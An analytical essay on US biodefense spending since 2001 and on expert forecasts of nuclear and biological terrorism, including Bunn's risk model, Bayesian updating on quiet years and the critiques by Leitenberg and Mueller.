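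The first large contract went to VaxGen, a small Californian company whose AIDS vaccine had failed in trials. In November 2004 it agreed to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, made from a single purified protein, for about $879 million. The vaccine proved unstable, and regulators put a planned trial on hold. In December 2006 VaxGen missed its deadline for starting the trial, and HHS cancelled the contract. Sell and Watson record that $877 million went back into the fund.

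Payment on delivery protected taxpayers from most of the loss, but NIH had already spent $240 million scaling up this type of vaccine, and the country had lost two years. HHS relied on the older anthrax vaccine instead, eventually buying 28.75 million doses through BioShield for about $24 each, twice what VaxGen's would have cost.

The same payment rule meant that small firms had to get through years of development with little income. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS agency that pays companies while they develop a product. By 2013 about $2 billion had been transferred out of the BioShield fund, most of it to BARDA and $137 million to pandemic influenza.

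According to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, BioShield had added 11 products to the national stockpile by 2014, but people still disputed whether it had succeeded. The purchases included treatments for inhaled anthrax and a botulism antitoxin ($415 million for 200,000 doses). If success means stocking products that did not exist before, BioShield succeeded for several diseases, though late and at a high price per dose.

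### Smallpox, air samplers and port monitors

In December 2002 the administration announced that it would vaccinate about 10 million health workers, emergency workers, police and troops against smallpox, then offer the vaccine to the public in 2004. The armed forces vaccinated hundreds of thousands of people. The first civilian stage was meant to cover about half a million health workers but reached only about 40,000.

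The smallpox vaccine contains a live virus, and in the past it had killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time. Some people vaccinated in the new campaign developed heart inflammation. Congress did not pass a law to compensate the injured until April 2003, months after the campaign began. Health workers were weighing a small but known risk against an attack whose likelihood nobody would state. By that spring, inspectors and troops had found no smallpox in Iraq.

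The campaign was cheap. Sell and Watson list a $100 million supplement for smallpox and $42 million for compensation. Meanwhile the government bought enough vaccine for the whole population, which removed the shortage that was central to the Dark Winter exercise. Vaccine that stays in a freezer until a first case appears puts nobody at risk beforehand, so the health workers' refusal probably did the country little harm.

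BioWatch, which the government launched in 2003, places air samplers in large cities. Technicians collect the filters, usually once a day, and laboratories test them for the DNA of a handful of pathogens. A warning can therefore arrive more than a day after a release, but it could still save many lives, because antibiotics readily cure anthrax in the first two or three days after exposure. The system has cost between $78 million and $115 million a year, or a total of $747 million from 2007 through the 2014 budget request. *Biosurveillance*, a review article, gives $13.7 million for 2005, which covers only running costs such as labour and supplies.

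By 2014 BioWatch had raised well over a hundred alarms, all caused by naturally occurring microbes or other things unrelated to an attack. Because no attack took place, this record does not show whether the system would have missed one. It does suggest that a mayor would find it hard to order a mass distribution of antibiotics based on a filter result alone. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to replace the samplers with "Generation 3" machines that would test the air on the spot. The administration requested no money for them in its 2014 budget, and the department cancelled the project that year.

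The government put radiation monitors at land crossings and seaports to guard against nuclear weapons, and by about 2010 nearly every container arriving by sea passed one. The monitors are good at finding the strongly radioactive materials that would go into a dirty bomb. They are much worse at finding highly enriched uranium, the material best suited to a crude nuclear weapon, because it gives off little radiation and some lead can hide it. Cat litter and ceramic tiles also set off false alarms. DHS spent more than $200 million on a monitor meant to tell materials apart better, which cost several times as much as the old one, but abandoned it in the early 2010s after auditors criticised its tests.

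The radiation monitors have not caught a terrorist with a bomb. They may have deterred one, but a smuggler who knew about them could have avoided them by coming ashore elsewhere. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which ran the monitoring program from 2005, still asked for $304 million in 2015, about three times the annual cost of BioWatch.

### The microbiologists' letter

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised an open letter to the director of NIH that *Science* published in March 2005. According to Miller's *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, 758 microbiologists signed it. They compared NIAID grants from 1996 to 2000 with those from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the priority bioweapons agents had risen from 33 to 497, while grants on harmless model microbes had fallen from 490 to 289 and those on other disease-causing microbes from 627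 to 457. The signatories called this a misdirection of priorities and a crisis for their field.

NIAID published its reply, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), within two weeks. It objected that the second period was eight months shorter than the first, which is true, but correcting for this only reduces the falls from 41% to 32% for model microbes and from 27% to 16% for other pathogens. A better objection was that the signatories had looked at grants from four review panels, while by 2004 thirty panels were reviewing NIAID's work on bacterial physiology. NIAID added that from 2003 biodefense money had paid for studies of anthrax and plague that general microbiology funds used to support, which left room for more grants on other microbes.

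The institute's own accounts support its main claim. Its budget for everything except biodefense rose 52%, from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005. The number of project grants outside biodefense peaked at 3,478 in 2003 and fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, still above the 3,168 of 2000. In 2004 applicants had nearly equal chances of a grant, 25.9% in biodefense and 23.5% outside it.

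The signatories were wrong that biodefense had shrunk the rest of the institute's budget, but they were closer to right about priorities. Between 2002 and 2005 NIAID's budget grew by almost $2 billion, and three of every four new dollars went to biodefense.

Whether this took money from other research depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. NIAID argued that the administration had decided to spend $1.5 billion a year on biodefense research and would have given it to the Defense Department or DHS if NIH had not taken it. NIAID had an interest in saying so, but its account is plausible because Congress voted the money in response to the anthrax letters. If the account is right, microbiologists gained from the programme, though taxpayers could still ask why nobody offered the same amount for the diseases that were killing people.

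Leitenberg, the arms control specialist, raised that question in the *Los Angeles Times* in early 2006. He compared the more than $7 billion a year going to bioterrorism with the $3.8 billion in emergency money that Congress had just voted for pandemic influenza. The anthrax letters had killed five people. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 killed roughly 890,000 Americans, an average of about 9,000 a year over the century. A biological attack that would kill one million Americans would need a yearly chance of nearly 1% to match this in expected deaths.

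The comparison is fair but limited. It is based on a century in which nobody tried a large attack on the United States, and most of the deaths occurred in 1918, before antibiotics and influenza vaccines. It also implies that the two budgets compete, although a hospital prepared for a smallpox outbreak can cope better with influenza.

### What the money did in real epidemics

The defence of the spending is that it was useful in the epidemics that followed, even though the feared attacks did not happen. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes how money after 2001 let many of the roughly 2,000 in the United States buy equipment, hire staff and stay open around the clock. According to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*, BARDA awarded $959 million between 2010 and 2019 for new antibiotics, which are also needed against the drug-resistant infections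 that kill people every day.

When H1N1 influenza spread in 2009, the government could send states antiviral drugs and masks from the stockpile, and local health departments ran vaccination clinics with staff and plans that bioterrorism grants had paid for. But the existing budget was far too small. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. National Health Security* notes that the responses to H1N1, Ebola and Zika all depended on extra money from Congress. Most of the H1N1 vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

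The part of the biodefense programme that helped most with COVID-19 was probably the BioShield law, which let regulators allow unlicensed products in an emergency. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* traces this power to the politics that followed the anthrax letters. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached Americans under it in December 2020. BARDA, by then fourteen years old, already had staff who knew how to contract for unproven vaccines, and it managed much of the federal investment in them. NIAID had been funding research on the related SARS coronavirus from its biodefense budget since at least 2005. It is hard to say how much of this a country without a bioterrorism programme would have improvised. Other rich countries also authorised vaccines within weeks of the United States, some of them before it.

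The government handed out tens of millions of masks from the Strategic National Stockpile in 2009 and never replaced most of them, while it went on buying anthrax vaccine. Hospitals ran short of masks in the spring of 2020 because the government had put preparing for an anthrax attack ahead of preparing for a pandemic.

Mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, provides the cleanest test of this spending, because hardly anyone but a government afraid of smallpox would have paid for the vaccine and antiviral used against it. BioShield had spent $505 million on 20 million doses of a safer smallpox vaccine and $433 million on 1.7 million courses of the antiviral. Both products were ready when mpox spread across the United States in 2022. Clinics gave more than a million doses of the vaccine, and it worked. But most of the doses the government had bought years before had expired, and it had only a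 few thousand usable doses in the country when the outbreak began. The antiviral did not heal patients faster than a placebo in two trials whose results were released in 2024.

These benefits came disproportionately from the general-purpose programmes, which Congress and successive administrations let shrink. Sell and Watson found that the 2014 request for state and local preparedness was 30% below the 2002 level, and the request for hospitals was 46% below the 2006 level. Funding prompted by terrorism was hard to keep as the memory of the anthrax letters faded, even though the laboratories and nurses were useful every year.

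### The budget since 2014

From fiscal 2015, the analysts who compiled the civilian series widened it to "health security", which includes chemical, nuclear and natural threats, so later totals are not comparable with earlier ones. Watson and Watson estimated the 2017 total at $12.9 billion. About 13%, or $1.7 billion, was for bioterrorism, about 20% for radiological and nuclear threats, and 10% for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases. More than half went to multi-purpose programmes.

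The first Trump administration asked for less health security funding. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President’s proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* (2017) puts the proposed cut at $1.25 billion, or 9%, and the center counted a further 4% cut in the fiscal 2019 request. COVID-19 then brought BARDA tens of billions of dollars in emergency money, so the years from 2020 to 2022 are useless as a guide to the ordinary budget.

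The second Trump administration has cut more deeply. Feller (2025), in *Moving Backward on Biodefense?*, reported a 25% cut in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's workforce. In August 2025 HHS wound down 22 BARDA projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type that had worked fastest against COVID-19. The fiscal 2026 budget request proposed cutting BARDA by about a third. In the same budget, DHS proposed dissolving its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which had taken over both BioWatch and nuclear detection in 2018, and dividing its work among other parts of the department.

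In July 2026 HHS's preparedness agency, ASPR (2026), estimated that five more years of funding at the proposed 2026 level would leave the government $33.5 billion short of what it needs for drugs, vaccines and similar products. The agencies that would spend the money produced the estimate. About 65% of the need is for emerging diseases and for products that would work against many threats. Pandemic influenza is the largest single threat on the list.

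## Forecasts of a mass-casualty attack and what happened

Whether this spending made sense depends partly on how likely a large attack was. After 2001, several prominent specialists estimated the probability of such an attack by a specific date, and those dates have passed.

### Nuclear terrorism

In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense under Clinton, wrote that "on the current path" a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the decade ahead was "more likely than not". He based this on personal judgement rather than a calculation. The forecast was also conditional on governments staying on that path, and Allison wanted them to change it by locking up the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

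Senator Richard Lugar, who had worked with Nunn to create the American programme to secure Soviet weapons, collected a wider range of opinion. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) published answers from 85 of the 132 specialists he had approached, including Allison, Nunn and Cohen, and cautioned that this was not a scientific poll. The median respondent put the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world within ten years, at 20%. The average was 29.2%, because some people gave very high figures, including four who answered 100%. CBS News reported the averages. The question also covered attacks by governments, although 79% of respondents thought terrorists were more likely to be responsible.

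Lugar added that the chance of some type of WMD attack within ten years was "as much as 70%". He warned against calculating this figure by compounding the separate answers, because the risks were not independent. Compounding the medians for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks nevertheless gives 67%. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined figure would be 40%, the median for a radiological attack. A 2005 Bellona Foundation report, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL, 2024) lists among the works citing the survey, misreported the 70% in its headline as the chance of a *nuclear* terrorist act.

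The survey's questions about how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons are a better test of the respondents' judgement, because the answers were numbers. The median respondent expected two new nuclear-armed states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. By 2025 there had been one, North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006. Only three of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question had predicted fewer than two. In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), one respondent already called the findings pessimistic.

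Some estimates were higher. The physicist Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told a congressman in 2007 that he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though he said it could be 10%. A contributor to Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and thought the yearly chance was about a tenth of Garwin's figure.

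Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, set out his assumptions so that others could change them. He supposed that two groups were capable of an attack and that each had a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or its material. That makes 0.6 attempts a year. For each of four routes, he multiplied the chance that a group would choose it by the chance that it would work:

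- theft by outsiders, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
- theft by insiders, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- purchase on the black market, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06
- supply by a state, 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

Bunn estimated that one attempt in five would obtain a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. He gave a group that succeeded a 40% chance of turning what it obtained into a working bomb, and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The probability that an attempt would end in an explosion is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and the risk over ten years is 29%. Bunn put the loss from an explosion at $4 trillion, so the expected loss is $1.17 trillion per decade.

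Bunn offered these inputs as one plausible set. Halving both the chance of acquiring the material and the chance of making it work reduces the ten-year risk to 8%. He counted between three and six known attempts in fifteen years, which comes to a 10% to 20% chance per year for each of two groups, and raised this to 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Without that adjustment, his formula gives a ten-year risk of about 11% to 21% instead of 29%. The result also depends on how many steps an analyst divides the path into. The political scientist John Mueller counted twenty obstacles and arrived at a far lower probability.

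Bunn remarked that his 29% estimate matched the average in Lugar's survey by chance. The match does not confirm either figure, because Bunn chose his inputs and Lugar's respondents were guessing.

### "More likely than not" by the end of 2013

In December 2008 a commission created by Congress and chaired by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The commissioners forecast that, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. They thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. The commission's 2009 progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*, lists Allison as a member. He therefore contributed to three of the best-known forecasts, so they are less independent than they look.

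Graham and Talent gave the reasons for their forecast in the WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), a report card on the government. They wrote that terrorists were trying to get such weapons, that the weapons suited their tactics, that their networks had global reach and organizational skill, and that the materials and technology were spreading. These are reasons to worry, but they do not show that an attack was more likely than not by 2013. The chairmen also wrote that biological weapons were "well within their present capabilities", but in the next sentence they wrote that al Qaeda would acquire the capability if it recruited skilled bioscientists. A critic complained in the Cato Institute's *predicting alarmism* that in more than 100 pages the commissioners never explained how they reached "more likely than not".

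According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commissioner Henry Sokolski said the prediction depended on a government estimate under which the attack might be a single letter that killed one or several people or an "extremely unlikely" nuclear explosion, or might not happen at all. Graham replied in effect that small attacks matter too, because the anthrax letters had killed five people but cost billions of dollars. That is true, but people who read the forecast in a newspaper were unlikely to picture a letter.

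The qualifiers soon disappeared. By January 2010 the chairmen were telling the government to plan as if what was likely "WILL occur", and they said the coming attack would fundamentally change life in the world's democracies. This is close to Cheney's rule, but with a higher probability threshold. Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues (2011), in *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, changed "more likely than not" to "very likely", although they were writing for scientists and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

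The commission's forecast came true only in a literal sense, and no attack like the one the chairmen described in 2010 took place. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing ricin, a poison made from castor beans, to President Barack Obama and a senator. Nobody fell ill, but ricin is a biological toxin, so the letters could be counted as fulfilling the forecast. American criminal law also counts ordinary bombs as weapons of mass destruction, and that same month prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using one. Attacks like these would have justified very little of what the chairmen asked for.

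### A Delphi study and a bet

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 59 people with backgrounds in biology, medicine, public health and security on how likely a biological attack affecting at least 100 people was within ten years. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. The average answer was 57.5%, and participants trained in biology gave lower figures. The average is little help in estimating the actual risk, because the answers still ranged from 1% to 100% and a group with no information might give a similar average. No attack of that size is publicly known to have occurred by the end of the forecast period in 2025. The absence of one would be unremarkable, because a 57.5% forecast leaves a 42.5% chance of no attack.

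The British astronomer Martin Rees bet on the Long Bets website that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident as bad as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, for $400 to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), an essay the two men wrote together, explains why they postponed the decision when the bet fell due. COVID-19 had easily passed a million casualties, but the wording of the bet excluded natural pandemics. In January 2021 most experts thought the virus had come from animals, but both men agreed that nobody could rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan.

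In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, who thought Rees deserved to win, found in December 2024 that none had done so. Pinker expected to win even though he put the chance of a leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak. The rule favoured Pinker because it required cautious agencies to take a position. Whether a leak caused the pandemic remains an open scientific question. *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026) reported that Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the Biden White House's response to COVID-19, had come to think a leak the most likely explanation. If he is right, Rees would have foreseen an accident, but the forecasts of terrorism would still not have come true.

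### The record to 2026

No terrorist has detonated a nuclear weapon or a dirty bomb. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, the only known deaths from biological attacks by terrorists since September of that year. People have mailed ricin to American officials several times without killing anyone.

Terrorists did more harm with chemical weapons. Al Qaeda in Iraq attached chlorine to truck bombs, one of which killed more than twenty people in Ramadi in April 2007, though the blast probably killed more of them than the gas did. Its successor, Islamic State, repeatedly fired mustard agent and chlorine in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017. Its shelling of the Iraqi town of Taza in March 2016 killed at least one child and injured hundreds of people. The death toll from terrorists' chemical weapons since 2001 is probably in the low hundreds, even including people killed by the explosives.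 The United States and its allies attributed the deadliest chemical attack of the period, with sarin near Damascus in August 2013, to the Syrian government.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allison, 2004 | Nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years | Over 50% | Did not happen |
| Lugar, 2005 | Nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere within ten years | Median 20%, average 29% | Did not happen |
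| Lugar, 2005 | Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" within ten years | Median 20%, average 33% | Did not happen |
| Lugar, 2005 | Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" within ten years | Median 15%, average 31% | Arguable, because of Iraq |
| Lugar, 2005 | Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city within ten years | Median and average 40% | Did not happen |
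| Bunn, 2006 | Terrorist nuclear explosion anywhere within ten years | 29% in his example | Did not happen |
| WMD Commission, 2008 | Terrorist use of a WMD anywhere by the end of 2013 | Over 50% | True only if a ricin letter counts |
| Boddie and colleagues, 2015 | Biological attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years | Average 57.5% | None publicly known |
| Rees, bet agreed 2017 | Bioterror or bioerror with a million casualties, starting by the end of 2020 | None stated | Depends on the origin of COVID-19 |

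The pattern is hard to miss. Only the loosely worded forecasts and the one that includes accidents have any claim to have come true.

### What quiet years prove

A 29% forecast of an attack implies a 71% chance of no attack, so the absence of one doesn't prove the forecast wrong. It is still evidence against the forecast, and Bayes' rule shows how much. An analyst in the mid-2000s might have thought it equally likely that the risk of nuclear terrorism was 29% per decade or 1% per decade. If the higher figure is right, the chance of two decades without an attack is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.50. If the lower one is right, it is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. After two decades without an attack, the analyst's belief in the higher figure should fall from 50% to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.98), or about 34%.

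The same calculation with other high estimates, each starting level with 1%, gives very different results.

| Higher estimate, per decade | Chance of two quiet decades if it is right | Belief in it afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89% (Garwin's 20% a year) | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 29% | 50% | 34% |
| 8% | 85% | 46% |

Years without an attack count against an estimate to the extent that the estimate made an attack likely. Someone who believes the chance of an attack is 50% per decade should be surprised by twenty quiet years. Someone who believes it is 1% expects an attack about once in a thousand years and would see twenty quiet years 98 times out of 100, so quiet years hardly help distinguish 1% from zero. In the even-odds example, it would take about 43 quiet years to push belief in the 50% estimate below one in twenty, and nearly 90 to do the same for 29%.

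This makes Allison's forecast look poor but doesn't count against Bunn's lower cases. The analyst who started at even odds would have lowered their average estimate of the risk from 15% per decade to about 10.5%, which is still an expected loss of roughly $420 billion per decade using Bunn's estimate of what an attack would cost. That result depends heavily on the starting odds, which were generous to the higher figure. Someone who initially gave the higher figure only a one in ten chance would now give it about one in twenty, and would put the risk at about 2.5% per decade.

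Preventive measures make these forecasts harder to test. Allison and the commissioners forecast what would happen if governments did not act, but governments then removed bomb material from vulnerable sites and broke up much of Al Qaeda's leadership, among other measures. In Bunn's example, counterterrorism removes a fifth of the capable groups and cuts the success rate of the rest by 40%. By his formula, this lowers the ten-year risk from 29% to about 15%. (He printed 9.4% because he applied the cut to the yearly risk, 0.034, instead of the risk per attempt, 0.056.) At 15% per decade, there is a 72% chance of two decades without an attack, so the absence of one proves little. The record since 2001 reflects only the risk that remained with these defences in place.

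But a forecast can't be proved wrong if every year without an attack is credited to prevention. If defences had stopped a series of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, investigators should have found evidence, such as terrorists with plutonium or a working culture of plague. Police in Georgia and Moldova did seize small amounts of highly enriched uranium around 2010, but from smugglers who were looking for a buyer and had no publicly known link to a terrorist group. The commission's chairmen also weakened the case for prevention when they wrote in January 2010 that the risk had continued to grow, and gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. By their own account the world had not acted with great urgency, so the condition attached to their forecast held for at least the first year.

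Rees raises a different objection, that rare and extreme events dominate the total risk, so a single loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains. He is right that a short record provides little evidence about how likely the most extreme events are, but for the same reason it cannot support a high estimate of their likelihood.

### The official risk assessment

In April 2004 Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats, and DHS completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. Its analysts modeled attacks with 28 disease agents and toxins using an event tree, a diagram that branches at every step from the terrorists' choice of agent to the treatment of victims. Experts estimated the probabilities of the branches, and a computer combined them with casualty estimates to rank the agents, partly to help officials decide which drugs and vaccines to buy.

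DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the method. In a 2008 report subtitled *A Call for Change*, the council's committee said DHS should not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

The committee's main objection was that an event tree with fixed probabilities doesn't account for terrorists adapting to defences. Such a tree suits a nuclear reactor, where a valve fails at some rate whatever the engineers do elsewhere. Suppose experts estimate a 60% chance that a group would choose anthrax, and the government then stockpiles enough antibiotics to halve the deaths from anthrax. In a tree with fixed probabilities, the stockpile would still save lives in 60% of attacks. But a group that knew about the antibiotics might switch to another agent, and much of the benefit would disappear. The committee wanted analysts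 to model terrorists' choices as decisions that respond to defences. Bunn's model has the same weakness, as he partly acknowledged when he noted that groups would probably try for a bomb when they saw a good chance of getting one.

The committee also thought the model was far too complicated for the knowledge behind it. Experts with almost no data had to supply detailed probability distributions for many branches, and the elaborate calculations that followed made their guesses look precise without improving them. DHS had also reported each agent's share of the total risk but not the size of the total, so an agent responsible for 30% of the risk might be a grave danger or a negligible one. The ranking could help an official decide whether to prioritize anthrax or plague, but not whether to prioritize bioterrorism or influenza, the choice Leitenberg was pressing in the same year.

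Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues replied in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010 that no single method was likely to be enough and that event trees were still useful as one of several. Their argument is reasonable, because a decision model needs numbers for what terrorists want and know, and those are no easier to obtain than the probabilities in an event tree.

### Why the estimates ran high

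In "Predicting Peril or the Peril of Prediction?" (2011), the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz divided writers on CBRN terrorism into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists. He argued that their predictions were weak because there were too few attacks to learn from, and experts filled the gap with the same mental shortcuts as everyone else. For example, people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it, and they are usually more confident than their knowledge warrants. Detailed scenarios like Dark Winter make an attack easy to picture, which can make it seem more likely than it is.

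The choice of respondents probably mattered too. Lugar invited specialists in preventing proliferation, many of whom had devoted their careers to it, and none of those who answered thought their country was spending too much on the problem. Pinker, arguing his side of the bet, suggested as another reason that audiences see pessimists as serious and responsible and optimists as naive. A specialist's reputation may never recover from dismissing an attack that then happens, but it suffers little from warning of one that doesn't.

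In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which biorisk experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions, forecast biological risks. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the experts' median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.8%. For human extinction from such a pathogen, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. The experts expected more biological attacks killing at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer killing at least 100,000. The tournament's questions were far more precise than forecasts about "a weapon of mass destruction", but the probabilities were so low that most of a century without a catastrophe would do little to show which group was more accurate.

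## The case that the threats were exaggerated

Well before the forecast dates passed, two scholars had argued that the high estimates were wrong. Leitenberg based his case about biological weapons on what states and terrorists had done. Mueller, writing about nuclear weapons, had almost no attempts to examine, so he counted the steps a terrorist would have to get right.

### Leitenberg on biological weapons

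*Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg 2005), a monograph for the US Army War College, opens with two statements from that year. Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, had told the World Economic Forum that "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today is biological" and that an attack was inevitable within ten years. Tara O'Toole, who developed the Dark Winter scenario, had called bioterrorism one of the most pressing problems on the planet. Leitenberg replied, "No. Absolutely not," and pointed out that malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS together killed about 5 million people a year. That comparison cannot refute Frist, who was talking about what might happen, so Leitenberg's argument depends on four claims about likelihood.

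One argument is that few states had biological weapons programmes and that the number was not growing. American officials said that four countries had offensive programmes in 1972, ten in 1989, twelve in 1997 and thirteen in 2001, and commentators described a steady spread. But South Africa had ended its programme by 1995, and Iraq had dropped its own under pressure from United Nations inspectors. American and British teams found in late 2003 that Libya had never had one, and Washington withdrew its charge against Cuba in 2004. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009) put the official count at about six. That count includes only programmes that intelligence agencies knew about. Iraq had hidden one for years in the 1980s, and in 2005 Russia was still refusing foreigners access to its military laboratories.

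He also found no evidence that any state had helped terrorists get biological weapons. About ten former Soviet scientists, most of them from institutes outside the main weapons programme, had moved to countries that worried American officials. The American team that searched Iraq after the invasion knew of one scientist from Saddam's old weapons programmes who had helped insurgents or terrorists, and he did so after the government had fallen.

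The third claim is that the groups that tried to make these weapons showed little skill. Aum Shinrikyo spent about four years trying and never obtained a virulent strain. Leitenberg concluded that al-Qaeda had not obtained one either by the time American troops overran its Afghan bases in late 2001.

Finally, Leitenberg argued that official statements went far beyond this record. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, he blamed the word "bioterrorism". Once officials applied it to any use of germs by anyone, they could credit terrorists with abilities that only states had. In Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise, terrorists spread smallpox as a dry powder, which neither the American nor the Soviet weapons programme had ever made. In 2008 a senior homeland security official illustrated "the current biological threat environment" for Congress with a modelled attack on Providence, Rhode Island,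 and named no group able to carry it out. The WMD Commission's report, *World at Risk*, forecast an attack by 2013, but Leitenberg found that the commissioners accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological abilities were "rudimentary".

The weakest part of Leitenberg's case concerns the future. In *Bioweapons*, a 2005 review of an earlier Leitenberg book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Alan Pearson agreed that a large attack was unlikely and would remain so for some time. But he thought that the record was too thin to reveal a trend and that Leitenberg had dealt too briefly with advances in biology. Leitenberg answered that experts had been predicting a breakthrough for terrorists for nearly twenty years, and that states were better placed to exploit new techniques. That is a fair reply to people who say an attack is imminent, but it gives no reason to think the techniques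 will never reach a small group.

Frist also supported his argument by quoting health officials who thought an influenza pandemic was almost inevitable and feared that H5N1 bird flu would cause it. H5N1 did not, although other viruses caused pandemics in 2009 and 2020. The officials could reason from three influenza pandemics in the previous century, but Frist had no large biological attack by terrorists to reason from.

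### Can warnings create the threat?

Leitenberg blamed American warnings for al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons. He wrote that if terrorists ever succeed with such a weapon, much of the blame will belong to the Americans who kept explaining how useful it would be.

The dates fit this claim in al-Qaeda's case. He puts the start of its biological work in 1997 or 1998, and Defense Secretary Cohen held up his bag of sugar on television in November 1997. They do not fit Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological work began in 1990, before the alarm in Washington. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Publicity can make a group want a weapon, but if lack of skill is what stops terrorists, publicity matters much less than he suggests.

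Warnings can also prevent what they predict. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Mueller treats this as a typical false alarm. Allison (2009) replied in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* that Kennedy's refusal to accept that future helped produce the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the world had only eight or nine nuclear states as a result. A warning is more likely to work this way when the people who hear it control the dangerous material, as governments do with enriched uranium.

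### Mueller's twenty steps

Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, took the route to a terrorist bomb that most analysts considered likeliest, in which a group steals highly enriched uranium, builds a crude weapon and smuggles it into the target country. He divided it into twenty steps, which fall into three stages:

- **Getting the uranium (seven steps).** The group finds a poorly guarded store, reaches it unnoticed, corrupts several insiders, keeps them all loyal, and seizes material that is genuine and good enough. It then carries the uranium across the country under pursuit and over a border with smugglers who resist any reward.
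- **Building the bomb (eight steps).** It equips a machine shop without arousing suspicion, recruits skilled and loyal scientists, and gathers them there without anyone noticing their absence. It has precise blueprints and makes no serious mistake. Nobody on the team lets anything slip, the police do not find the shop, and the neighbours do not wonder about it.
- **Delivering it (five steps).** It moves a device weighing a ton or more to a border, ships it to the target country, has a trained team waiting there, gets the device to that team, and sets it off without interference or a dud.

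He gave the terrorists a 50% chance of success at each of the twenty steps, which he thought far too generous for nearly all of them. Their chance of completing all twenty would then be 1 in 1,048,576. At one chance in three per step, it would be 1 in 3,486,784,401. He called the calculation illustrative and concluded, less precisely, that the odds are far below one in a thousand.

The answer is extremely sensitive to the chance of success at each step. The last column below assumes a dozen separate attempts, about as many as Mueller could envision.

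| Chance at each step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of twelve succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 290 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 87,000 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 90% | 12% | 79% |

Bunn's model, which gave a ten-year risk of 29%, put the chance that one attempt succeeds at 5.6%, or about one in eighteen. If an attempt takes twenty steps, that implies about an 87% chance of success at each. Lowering the chance at each step to 50% reduces the overall chance to about one in a million. Nobody has measured the chance of success at a typical step.

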